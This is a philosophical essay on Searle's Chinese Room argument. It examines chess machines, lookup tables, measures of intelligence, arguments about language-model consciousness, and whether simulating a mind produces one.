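Searle gave his own "Chess Room Argument" in his review of Kurzweil, two years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, usually looking about twelve levels ahead. It scored each final position using some 8,000 factors, such as how freely the pieces could move, and worked backwards to find the best next move. Kurzweil suggested it was doing more thinking than Kasparov. Searle asked what it could have been thinking about, since its symbols might just as well have stood for baseball plays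 or dance steps. A man could follow the same program from a book and win without understanding anything about chess.

Chess is a worse example than Chinese for Searle's point about symbols. The word "hamburger" refers to something outside the language, but a knight is whatever moves as a knight does. We can play chess with bottle caps, and dancers would be playing chess if they had the same starting positions, legal moves and way of winning. An operator who worked out all the rules from the symbols would therefore have learned most of what there is to know about what the symbols mean. He might still not know that it was a game, or care who won, and Searle counted Kasparov's thoughts about victory and defeat among the differences between him and Deep Blue.

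We can't reasonably deny that the whole system plays chess intelligently, in the sense that it has the capacity to play well. The operator alone doesn't have this capacity and would lose to a beginner without the book. Searle said that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers. They deserve much of the credit, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov without the machine, just as a champion's coach may be unable to beat the champion's opponents.

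It is harder to say whether the system understands the game. The operator's ignorance doesn't settle the question, for the reasons that supporters of the systems and virtual mind replies give, and neither do the system's victories. Suppose the operator memorises the program and works out winning moves in his head. He could beat a master by post, but he wouldn't know what to do with a wooden board and pieces, and he couldn't explain why his opponent had resigned.

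But these are also things he can't *do*, and a larger program could do them. It could recognise the pieces through a camera and explain the resignation, and the operator could run it without learning anything about chess. The more of grasp we describe as abilities, the more of it a program can have. Searle's conclusion requires grasp to be something more than these abilities.

In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino look for a middle position. They restrict Turing's test to the chess endgame, where they think an equivalent of Searle's argument applies, and consider what a machine's representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human cognition. This makes intelligence depend partly on how a machine finds its moves, but not on what the machine feels.

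### Does a machine's intelligence depend on an observer?

Searle later put his view more bluntly in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book warning about machines that far outperform people. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The newspaper Ny Tid quotes him as saying that intelligent machines have "absolutely zero" intelligence.

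His reason was his older claim that machines compute only relative to an observer. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite*, a 2017 blog post, quotes his example. Searle says he is really computing when he adds 2 and 2, whatever anyone else thinks, while his calculator only undergoes electrical changes that people can read as a sum. He had already applied this distinction to intelligence in 1999, when he called the intelligence of chess machines "observer-relative".

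But a machine can have a capacity whether or not anyone interprets what it does. Searle told Ny Tid that his computer had a better memory than his earlier ones, but that it wasn't having a Proustian experience of its early days as a box in a Chinese factory. He was surely right about the experience. Yet the computer can store more than the old ones, and this is as much a fact about it as its weight. Similarly, an autopilot that lands a plane safely in fog has done so whatever anyone thinks about it.

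Winning at chess is less straightforward, because chess exists only through human conventions. Searle included football games, money and marriage among the things that depend on observers, but he also held that there can be objective facts about them. Once people have agreed on the rules of chess, whether a king is in checkmate doesn't depend on what spectators think. Similarly, the marks in a mathematical proof express a theorem only to someone who can read them, but whether each line follows from earlier lines by the stated rules doesn't depend on the reader, and a simple program can check it.

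Searle could reply that people decide what counts as success. If the aim of chess were to lose, Deep Blue would have been hopeless. They do, but once the aim is clear, whether a machine can achieve it against many opponents is a fact about the machine. Searle's two senses of intelligence therefore leave out the possibility that a machine has a capacity independently of observers, even though that capacity isn't part of a mental life.

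The blog post objects that Searle's distinction is a quibble about words if a machine can argue with us about whether it is intelligent. This goes too far, because we might still want to know whether the machine is conscious. But we can judge how good its arguments are without knowing that.

### Is the room too slow?

Dennett thought the room wouldn't be intelligent even in a practical sense, because it would be too slow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is.

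The room would be slow. If the operator took one minute to examine each chess position and never slept, he would need about 380 years to examine as many as Deep Blue did in a second. Puccetti thought that even his much simpler chess room would be suitable only for games by post.

Maudlin answered that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle's main claim was about understanding, not quick thinking. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

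Dennett and Maudlin can both be right, because they are talking about different things. Dennett is talking about the capacity to cope with an environment, which depends on how fast the environment changes. A slow system can't dodge a car and will lose any game of chess with a clock. But a mathematical problem may stay open for a century, so even a very slow system might be the first to solve it.

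The speed objection helps defenders of strong AI in one way. They could claim that intelligence requires the right program running fast enough, and then the operator would no longer be a counterexample, because he is too slow. This is a good answer about practical intelligence. It is less convincing about grasp, because nobody has explained why doing the same steps faster would make meaningless symbols meaningful. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that it might, comparing the room to the magnet that moves too slowly to make visible light. But physicists know what changes when the magnet moves faster.

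### What better machines change

In 2001 Damper dismissed Searle's argument because it assumed a program that could pass Turing's test in Chinese. He thought such a program was so far beyond the technology of the time that it amounted to science fiction, and that nobody could learn anything from imagining it. That complaint is out of date, because chatbots now converse fluently in Chinese on almost any subject. By late 2026 AI systems had also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and other programs had checked some of the proofs line by line.

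These results settle many questions about intelligence as a capacity. If a system proves a theorem that experts had failed to prove, it is better than they were at that task, and it would be odd to call that description a metaphor. The results also undermine the idea that programs seem intelligent only because people are easily impressed by conversation, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how impressive it sounds.

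These successes don't refute Searle's claim about grasp, because he had already granted that machines could achieve them. In principle, someone could carry out by hand all the steps that led to the proof, just as they could run a chatbot, without knowing that it was about mathematics. Searle would add that the program as a whole knows no more than this person does. The proof doesn't show that he is right about that, either. Supporters of the systems reply can say that a system must grasp the key idea in a proof if it finds the idea, uses it elsewhere and explains it to a student, but this repeats their old disagreement with Searle using a more impressive example.

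Asking a machine whether it understands can't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT's first answer was that it understood English words, and its later answer was that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. People have written both kinds of statement about computers, and developers can train a chatbot to give either answer. By 2015, Schank had changed his view and held that no computer can understand what you tell it.

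Since Searle allowed for any level of performance, we can't use his argument to predict what AI will be unable to do. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh make this point in *AI prediction case study 3*, but try to derive a prediction from the intuitions behind the argument. Suppose two teams are trying to pass Turing's test, one with ordinary programming and the other with brain-like parts. If only the second team's machine could really understand, and if imitating understanding is harder than having it, the second team should be more likely to succeed. In fact, programs running on ordinary chips came first. This counts against the assumption that imitation is harder, but Searle's argument doesn't need that assumption.

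Anyone who argues that AI can't do a task because it doesn't understand must show that the task requires understanding. Bender and Koller tried to do this when they argued that an octopus that had learned only the patterns in two people's messages couldn't help one of them fend off a bear. Searle gave no such argument about chess, conversation or mathematics.

Searle tried to show that consciousness matters to one danger from AI. In a passage quoted in the discussion under Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), he accepts that behaviour is enough if we want a computer to fly planes or win at chess, but says that if we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, its malice has to be real, and that this requires consciousness. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that he found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill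 people, but unrealistic to imagine computers deciding to do so from their own desires.

If malice has to be a felt desire, Searle may be right that a machine can't have it. On his account, Deep Blue took Kasparov's pieces without wanting to. But Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance, and the harm a machine does also depends on its behaviour. Chalmers, quoted in the same forum discussion, proposed measuring intelligence purely by behaviour for this purpose, since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

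## Does it matter how the rulebook produces its answers?

If we judge intelligence purely by behaviour, it makes no difference how a machine arrives at its answers. Searle also thought it made no difference, but because he held that no program could produce understanding, whatever its rules. One could also hold that some ways of producing good answers involve intelligence and others don't.

### Aunt Bertha's conversations

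Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long test of typed conversation. Its programmers start with every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. They keep the ones in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies consistent, they might write down what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

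The machine stores all these conversations in a lookup table. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types another, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games don't show that he is good at chess.

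Block uses "intelligence" to mean thought or reason, not just the capacity to get results. He argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, so if it isn't intelligent, intelligence must depend partly on what happens inside. Block calls this view psychologism. It allows that Martians who processed information quite differently from us could still be as intelligent as we are. Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour, looking it up, isn't enough for intelligence. He says the machine's processing lacks "richness", and admits he can't say much about what richness is.

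*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine couldn't discuss that morning's news or carry on after its hour was up. But Block had pointed out that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and that few people could pass a test lasting ninety years. If the judge has only an hour and Aunt Bertha has been on a desert island, she and the machine could behave alike, and we would have to look inside to tell which was thinking.

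Searle's operator follows a program, and Schank's program worked out its answers from a script, whereas Block's machine looks its answers up in a table. The two thought experiments are easy to confuse, especially when people retell Searle's story with a book of ready-made answers. Block also argues only that *some* program could produce the right behaviour without intelligence, while Searle argues that *every* program could run without understanding. Defenders of strong AI claim only that the right program would be enough for a mind, so they can agree with Block that a lookup table is the wrong one.

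In a note on Searle's paper, Block himself disagrees with Searle, writing that some systems in which a person handles the symbols are intelligent. When such a system isn't intelligent, he thinks it's because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states.

### The Summation Room

Nobody could build Block's machine. On one estimate he considers, an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful possibilities for each. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to a definition of intelligence, but any machine we could actually build might still need to be intelligent to talk so well.

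In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque uses this possibility against Searle. He imagines a Summation Room, where people hand in twenty ten-digit numbers and an operator who doesn't know how to add has to hand back the total.

Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for all twenty. The operator looks up the answer and copies it out, which clearly isn't adding. But Book A would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, so it couldn't exist either.

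Book B is only a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table that gives a two-digit result for each pair of digits, and instructions for working through the columns of digits from right to left and carrying. The operator has to use the table about 600 times to get the total. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, since schools teach addition in much the same way.

Levesque also considers a book that relies on a device storing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which he puts at the limit of what engineers could build. The operator still has to combine many of its results to add twenty numbers, so Levesque counts this as addition too, with very large "digits". If the task were to add only two numbers, the operator could look up the answer in one step without knowing how to add.

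Levesque concludes that no book small enough to exist could give the right totals for twenty numbers unless it contained a method of adding. Because conversation in Chinese is much more complicated than addition, he thinks it is even less plausible that Searle could memorise a book that let him converse in Chinese and still not know the language.

Levesque is right that a usable book must contain a method. Whether its operator can add depends on what we count as being able to add. Suppose Book B uses ten unfamiliar shapes instead of digits, as Levesque allows. The operator would produce correct totals without realising that they were totals. Levesque says he would still know how to add, just as Bob can speak French without knowing that it is Alice's first language. But Bob understands French and lacks only a fact about Alice. The operator couldn't use his skill to find out how many eggs there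 were in two baskets, because he wouldn't know which shape went with which number of eggs.

We might still say that the operator can add, since carrying out the method is most of what we mean by adding. But understanding Chinese includes knowing what the sentences are about. He could have an excellent method for producing Chinese sentences and still not know this, just as he doesn't know what his shapes have to do with eggs.

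Levesque wrote that nobody yet had a clear picture of what a real book for Chinese would be like. Chatbots now provide that picture. They calculate each reply from a fixed set of numbers, rather than storing a reply to every possible conversation. Someone could still do these calculations by hand without learning any Chinese.

### A table that two chess masters couldn't beat

Some chess endgames have few enough positions for a table to be practical. Van Emden and Vellino report that a table of 98,304 entries, described in 1977, was enough to play king and pawn against king perfectly. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one of about 4 million entries for king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always win this endgame, but two International Masters who played it against Thompson's table in 1977 repeatedly failed to win. They wanted to know the main ideas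 behind the table's defence, but it contained only positions and moves.

A short program can also play the endgame by searching through possible moves and replies, which takes very little memory but a lot of time. The difference is much greater for the whole game of chess. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that the searching program would need about 10,000 bytes of code, though it would take impossibly long to run. A table with ten bytes for each of some 10<sup>50</sup> positions would need 10<sup>51</sup> bytes.

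Other programs use rules about kinds of position, or break the endgame into smaller goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Van Emden and Vellino argue that these programs would make the best use of money spent on memory and processing. People can also understand the reasons for the moves and carry out the steps themselves, whereas the table doesn't show why a move is good, and the full search is understandable but too long for a person to finish. Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that the table doesn't think, but object to treating the other programs as if they were no different.

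Block's machine might be unintelligent because people thought of all its clever replies beforehand, or because it only looks them up. Thompson's table helps to separate these two explanations. Thompson computed it from the rules of chess, so its defence wasn't copied from any master's play. It still seems wrong to say that the table understands the endgame, because it only finds a position and gives the move stored beside it. This supports a remark in one of Block's notes that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident.

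Van Emden and Vellino also try to show that a table couldn't hold ordinary conversations. With a vocabulary of 1,024 words, there are 2<sup>500</sup> sequences of 50 words, though most are nonsense. They assume that real text can be compressed to a quarter of its length, but they reduce the total only to 2<sup>498</sup>, when it should fall to about 2<sup>125</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>. This is fewer than the particles in the universe, contrary to what they say, but still far too many entries to store. Sequences of 150 words would give about 10<sup>113</sup>, so their conclusion holds for conversations of any reasonable length.

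### Does the rulebook know arithmetic?

Unlike these calculations, the proof in Choi (2026), *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, doesn't depend on how much a table can store. Someone outside the Chinese room could ask it to multiply any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and every entry in a table takes up some space, so no finite book could list all the answers. The rulebook must contain a method that also works for numbers its writers never considered. Choi concludes that "the intelligence is in the rulebook".

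Choi's measure of a system's intelligence, called intelligence density, is

*I* = log *N* / *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce for different inputs, and *C* is the length of a complete description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help us describe the other more briefly.

In a table, each new answer needs a new entry, so *C* grows much faster than log *N*, and the density falls towards zero. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, however long the numbers are. There are about 10<sup>2*n*</sup> pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so its density is roughly 6.6*n*/800, which increases without limit as *n* grows. For Choi, a system *knows* a subject if its density grows in this way while its description stays the same length. Otherwise it has only memorised answers, or can only compute them up to a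 fixed size.

Block's point about tests of fixed length is a problem for the proof. A judge can type only so many digits in an hour, so there are finitely many possible questions, and a finite table could answer them all. Removing the time limit wouldn't help, because people would also fail if the numbers they had to multiply took two hundred years to read.

Choi answers that a table for conversations of just 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries, more than the universe could hold. Block had already accepted this kind of limit. Choi adds that the table's density would be about 10<sup>−400</sup>, so the measure would correctly class it as memorising. But Block also thinks the table is unintelligent, and a measure that includes the length of a system's description depends on more than behaviour. Choi's definition is therefore much closer to Block's view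 than to the one Block was attacking.

The definition captures an important difference between having a general method and having a list of answers, but it is less convincing as a definition of intelligence. A few lines of code for adding numbers count as knowing addition, provided they can use as much scratch paper as they need, while a circuit that adds numbers of up to 64 digits doesn't, because longer numbers would require a bigger circuit. A multiplication program also has a higher density within its subject than a human brain, which Choi attributes to the brain's breadth. And since the formula doesn't measure whether answers are correct, a source of truly random output would technically satisfy it, so Choi has to rule this out by considering correctness separately.

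The proof excludes a kind of rulebook that Searle's argument doesn't need. He allowed the operator any program, including one with rules for carrying digits. An operator who follows those rules in Chinese may know no more about the questions than one who looks up the answers.

Choi also claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, at least in subjects where we can specify the correct answers. Choi argues that meaning in such a subject consists in choosing the right operations and putting them in the right order. If so, syntax does supply meaning, but this is what Searle denied. Choi calls the paper's account of intentionality "a competing frame rather than a refutation", which fairly describes the reply as a whole.

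### Swapping a chatbot for a table

Choi leaves consciousness aside. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Hoel (2026) uses lookup tables to argue that current language models are not conscious.

The argument starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory to predict someone's experience from what is happening inside them, then compare the prediction with what they infer from the person's behaviour. In an example from *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, a brain scan indicates that a woman is seeing red, and she tells the scientists that she sees a big red blob.

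Now suppose the scientists replace one system with another that gives the same outputs for the same inputs but works differently inside. Their inference stays the same, because it depends only on the outputs. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference. Hoel says the theory is false if this happens in every case. If the prediction could never change without the inference changing too, the theory only restates observable behaviour, and no experiment could count against it. Hoel calls such theories trivial and assumes they are false.

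He then defines a non-conscious system as one that only a trivial theory could count as conscious. A lookup table is his main example, because it has no inner activity for a theory to point to, only a list of inputs and outputs. (*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, as its title makes clear, takes the opposite view.)

Once a company has released a basic language model, the numbers that determine its replies no longer change. According to a theorem about neural networks, a network with a single layer of units between input and output could copy the model's replies as closely as we like, if the layer were wide enough. A table could then copy that network. Hoel calls the set of properties that differ between two such systems their substitution distance.

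A theory that counts the language model as conscious, but not the table, must rely on one of these differences, such as the model's many layers. But the outputs stay the same, so by Hoel's rule the theory is false. A theory that counts the table as conscious too is trivial. Hoel concludes that the model isn't conscious. Like Maudlin's Olympia, his argument replaces a busy machine with one that does very little, but Hoel's argument is about which theories we could test.

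Hoel also denies that a theory of consciousness could rely on the difference between the single-layer network and the table. He says they differ only in how much they compress the list of inputs and outputs. Choi's measure of intelligence gives higher scores for much the same kind of compression, so by Hoel's reasoning a system could score highly on it without being any closer to consciousness.

### When is a report good evidence?

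The table is a poor test of a theory because its reports are poor evidence of what it sees. Suppose it replaces the woman in the experiment and prints "I see a big red blob". A theory that says the table sees nothing would conflict with what we would infer from that sentence. But we should stop making that inference once we know that the sentence came from a lookup. Block's machine and the man who copied grandmasters' moves also show that knowing how an impressive performance was produced can change what it is evidence for.

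*Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* compares Hoel's method to identifying water by its appearance. Scientists who did this might make pure ethanol, which looks like water, and announce that they had disproved the theory that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. They should instead conclude that appearance isn't a reliable enough test for water.

Hoel considers the proposal to test theories only on people and ignore conflicting reports from substitutes. He objects that the behaviour of language models would then give us no reason to think they were conscious. But instead of ignoring all reports from machines, we can discount only those that we know the machine would have produced without any experience, as we do with a recorded voice. A table could print the same words as a language model, but that doesn't settle whether the model's reports are of this kind.

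The same critic objects to the step from "no testable theory counts this as conscious" to "this isn't conscious". Hoel says the assumption behind this step mainly makes his conclusions easier to state. Without it, he would describe language models as systems for which no non-trivial theory of consciousness is available. That would be an interesting result about theories, but it wouldn't disprove that ChatGPT is conscious.

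An earlier post, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof assumes without argument that two views are false: that consciousness is nothing more than its effects on reports and behaviour, and that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Hoel replied in the comments that both views are extreme, and that language models wouldn't be conscious under either. The critic disagrees that the second view rules out conscious language models, since a mind that could act on neurons might also act on circuits.

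### People, tables and learning

If the argument worked, it might seem to show that people aren't conscious either, since a big enough table could copy us too. Hoel answers that people learn continually. He calls a system static if the same input always gets the same output, apart from random variation and changes that its inputs didn't cause. A simple table is static, but a person isn't, because experiences change the brain. A table that copied your present reactions would therefore soon stop matching how you react.

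Language models stay the same during a conversation. They seem to learn because the software around them feeds the whole conversation back in with every new message. Hoel therefore suggests that consciousness may require continual learning, though he doesn't think learning would be enough by itself. He leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training.

Block's machine is a problem for this answer. If you ask it the same question twice, it can print "You just asked me that", because the programmers included conversations in which someone repeats a question. Block describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree. Each sentence you type moves the machine to a new branch. The input therefore changes the machine's internal state, so the machine isn't static by Hoel's definition.

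Hoel says a substitute for a learner must itself learn, for instance by changing its internal memory, or else depend on an outside record or on continual updates copied from the original. The tree machine keeps track of its own place in the tree, so it seems to count as a learner. Learning of this kind doesn't distinguish people from tables. A theory could require a richer kind, such as lasting changes in the connections between neurons. But without that kind of learning, a large enough tree could still match everything a person says in an hour, including whatever shows that they have learned. By Hoel's rule, the mismatch would count against the theory.

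Even if learning matters, that wouldn't support Searle's claim about every program, because a program can include rules for changing its own stored numbers after each conversation.

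## For which properties is a simulation the real thing?

Searle thought that a better program, even one that kept learning, would only be a better simulation of a mind. He argued in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, so there is no reason to expect simulated understanding to understand anything.

In The New York Review of Books in 1982, Searle applied this reasoning to thirst. He imagined a program that simulates what happens in a thirsty person's brain, running on a computer made of old beer cans, levers and windmills. The cans bang into one another in the same pattern as the person's firing neurons, and finally a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle asked whether anyone would believe that this machine was literally thirsty.

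The comparison with storms needs no operator, so it seems to work for any property at all. With F standing for the property, the inference is:

1. The computer simulates F.
2. So the computer doesn't have F.

This argument gives the right result for rain but the wrong one for arithmetic. An app that simulates a pocket calculator from the 1970s gives totals you can use on your tax return. A laptop that simulates an old chess computer can really beat you at chess. Changing the first line to "the computer *only* simulates F" doesn't help if "only" means that the computer doesn't have F, because the first line then assumes the conclusion.

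Searle knew his opponents would say that the mind is a special case because brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms don't. He answered that "processing information" could mean two things. If it means what people do when they think about a sum, computers don't do it, because the symbols mean nothing to them. If it means taking something in, transforming it and producing a result, stomachs and rainstorms do it too. This is a fair reply to a vague claim about information, but it doesn't show that thinking is like rain, where the simulation isn't the real thing, rather than like addition, where it is.

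### Hearts, legs and hurricanes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart or a real heart made of different materials, and whether people with artificial legs walk or only simulate walking. Most of us would say that they walk. People normally walk on living limbs, but walking doesn't require them.

These examples weaken Searle's argument less than they seem to. An artificial heart is a pump that moves blood, which a computer simulation of a heart doesn't do. Searle agreed that an artefact could have a mind if it had the relevant powers of a brain, just as the pump has the relevant power of a heart. So artificial hearts and legs show that we can sometimes replace the material, but not that running a program would be enough to produce a mind.

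Chalmers has a more useful test, based on his view that a well-designed simulation of something really has that thing's organisational invariants. These are the properties that depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among the thing's parts. To test whether a property is one of them, we can imagine moving the thing, stretching it, replacing small parts with others that do the same job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. If any of these changes could remove the property, it isn't an organisational invariant.

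Flying fails this test because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same organisation as one in the air. Digestion also fails, because if we gradually replaced a digestive system with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Being a tube of toothpaste fails because we could replace the toothpaste with peanut butter, and being a hurricane fails because a hurricane needs wind and air. Adding passes, at least if it means reliably producing the right totals, because we can replace a machine's gears with transistors and still get those totals.

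The simulation has to copy the organisation in enough detail. So even if understanding is an organisational invariant, a program that gives good answers but works very differently from a brain might understand nothing.

Chalmers also makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on a person's surroundings. For example, you can know that a bakery is open only if it is open. If it had closed, your brain could be in exactly the same state, but you would not know that it was open. A program can therefore supply at most what the brain contributes to knowledge.

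Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, denies that a simulation of thinking is real thinking. He compares thinking to heating, since a computer can simulate everything that happens in a furnace without warming the room. Chalmers replies to such comparisons that air is part of what we mean by a hurricane, but nothing similar is part of what we mean by thinking.

That reply is too quick, because we can't always tell what a thing requires from the meaning of the word for it. People knew what thirst was long before they knew anything about neurons. Searle compared the mind with photosynthesis, and thought scientists would have to find out whether a different chemistry could produce either one. So Searle and Harnad can accept Chalmers's test and hold that minds fail it. But they need another reason to think so, because the examples of storms and furnaces show only that some properties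 fail.

### Does a calculator add?

Dretske denied that adding machines really add. He thought that we do the adding and only use the machines. His reason, given in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), was that symbols carry numerical information only if they matter in some way to whatever is handling them.

In a passage from 1985 that Beckermann quotes, Dretske compared machines to a dog that can sniff out marijuana. Something in the dog's brain is a sign of marijuana and affects what the dog does, but the sign's meaning doesn't help explain the dog's behaviour. We could say the same of a calculator. It displays 12 because of the voltages in its circuits, and it would display the same shapes even if nobody had ever used them to stand for a number.

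Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, debate a short argument about Hauser's calculator, Cal. The argument is that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Hauser knows that most people will reject the conclusion, but he argues that the usual reasons for denying that Cal calculates would also imply that people don't calculate, or would make it impossible to know whether anyone else does.

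Dretske wanted symbols to have causal links with what they stand for. Numbers don't cause anything, so Hauser suggests that the most Dretske could require is the ability to count things. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count their own breaths, and Cal, Hauser's pocket calculator, can count key presses. Hauser also points out that strict requirements about perception would imply that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, meant little or nothing by most of the words in her books.

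Another objection is that Cal can't be thinking because it can do only one thing. Hauser imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to simulate Cal. Sparky can do many other things, but it would be odd to say that Sparky adds and Cal doesn't when both reach the same totals by following the same steps.

Hauser's answer about counting supplies the causal link that Dretske asked for, but it doesn't address the example of the dog. Dretske could say that Cal's record of three key presses affects what Cal does only because of its voltage, not because it means three. Rapaport's sensible compromise is that calculators think in a weak and unexciting sense but not in a stronger one. Searle had similarly written in 1980 that his adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". A simulation of an adding machine adds if adding is just this capacity, but if adding requires knowing what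 the numerals mean, the dispute is the same as the one about understanding Chinese.

### A dry storm

Searle's warning about simulations also applies to his own inference from a man who does a network's computations alone to the network itself. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, objects that this is the mistake Searle warned against, turned around. Searle had rejected inferences of this form:

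- S simulates X, and X has F, so S has F.

His own inference has this form:

- S simulates X, and S lacks F, so X lacks F.

If either form is invalid, so is the other. We could use the second form to prove that real storms are dry, because a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland makes the same objection to Searle's use of the room against computational theories of the mind in general.

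Copeland doesn't make this objection to the original argument about Schank's program, because the operator there is running a program that handles symbols, not simulating one. Copeland also accepts that an exact simulation of a computation *is* that computation. If a network understood Chinese purely because of its computations, an exact simulation of it would understand Chinese too.

Searle can use this point to repair his argument. His stated conclusion was that a network doesn't understand Chinese *solely* by doing computations. A real network of neurons might therefore still understand Chinese because of its chemistry. The repaired argument is valid if the simulation is exact and nothing in it understands Chinese.

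But the man's ignorance doesn't show that nothing in the simulation understands. Copeland imagines an AI group that kidnaps a man and imprints a program for proving theorems in logic on a small area of his brain. The man can't prove the theorems, or even understand the formulas he sees on a screen, but part of his brain proves them.

An exact simulation may also be impossible. Copeland doubts that people passing tokens to one another could copy a network with perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1994 result by Siegelmann and Sontag that no ordinary computer, even one with unlimited memory, can simulate certain networks whose connection strengths are real numbers, which can have infinitely many decimal places. If brains relied on such precision, the operator couldn't run a brain's program, and we could conclude nothing about it from his ignorance.

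Chalmers considers this unlikely, because random noise in the brain would swamp such tiny differences. A computer could then do what the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different, which is enough for a defender of AI. So the main weakness of the repaired argument is still that it relies on the man's report.

### Thirst and love

If being thirsty means needing water, the machine made of beer cans isn't thirsty, however the cans are arranged. But Searle was asking about thirst as people have it, which includes a feeling. People can have this feeling without needing water, because some medicines dry out the mouth even when they have had plenty to drink. So the fact that the machine doesn't need water is no evidence that it feels nothing.

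Whether the machine feels thirsty depends on whether experiences are organisational invariants, as Chalmers tried to show with a thought experiment in which chips replace neurons. If he is right, and the banging cans affect one another as the neurons would, the whole machine feels thirsty. The words on the can aren't evidence for either side, because they could be painted there whether or not the machine felt anything.

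An operator could run the same program after drinking a large glass of water, so that he wouldn't be thirsty at the start and would notice if he became thirsty. He would have to finish before he got thirsty in the ordinary way, because another drink might also quench any thirst the program had given him. His report would be as reliable as a report about pain but would have the same limitation, since any thirst the program produced might not be his.

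Love is a more complicated case. Suppose the program writes love letters in Chinese to a woman called Mei. The operator has never heard of Mei and doesn't love her. He can't read the letters, so he has no thoughts about her, and he could hardly be in love with her without any, even though people are sometimes in love without noticing it. His lack of love therefore follows from his not understanding Chinese, and it adds nothing to Searle's original evidence.

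Emotions also seem to involve the body. If being afraid includes having a racing heart, then no program is enough for fear, because a heartbeat isn't an organisational invariant. A defender of AI could accept this and say that a robot with the right sort of body might have emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 proposal by Tom Ziemke that layers of bodily regulation could give a robot a basis for both emotion and meaning. Searle would answer that signals from the robot's body are only more symbols to the operator, which is true, but the racing heart would belong to the robot and not to the operator.

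Emotions may not need these bodily changes. A musician who takes a beta blocker before a concert may have a steady pulse and still dread going on stage. If dread consists mainly of how someone feels, what they expect and what they want to avoid, it could be an organisational invariant, provided that feelings are too.

### The robot that smashes Tokyo

Searle imagined himself inside a robot and denied that either he or the robot acted intentionally. He doesn't intend to move the robot's arm, because he doesn't know that the symbols he manipulates move it. The robot, he said, simply moves as a result of its wiring and its program.

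Cole imagines the robot as enormous and rampaging through Tokyo while Searle, in the room inside it, follows the rules in his notebooks with no idea what is happening. Cole says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Searle isn't guilty of homicide, because he isn't the agent. Cole takes this, like the robot's answers about what it sees, as evidence that the operator is distinct from whoever responds in Chinese.

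Cole is right that the operator's innocence doesn't prove the robot innocent, but it doesn't show that the robot is an agent either. A landslide can flatten a town without any agent being involved. To show that the robot smashed Tokyo on purpose, we would need evidence that it had purposes, such as detours it took to reach particular buildings. Searle would say that a program could produce those detours without having any purposes, just as he said it could produce intelligent conversation without understanding.

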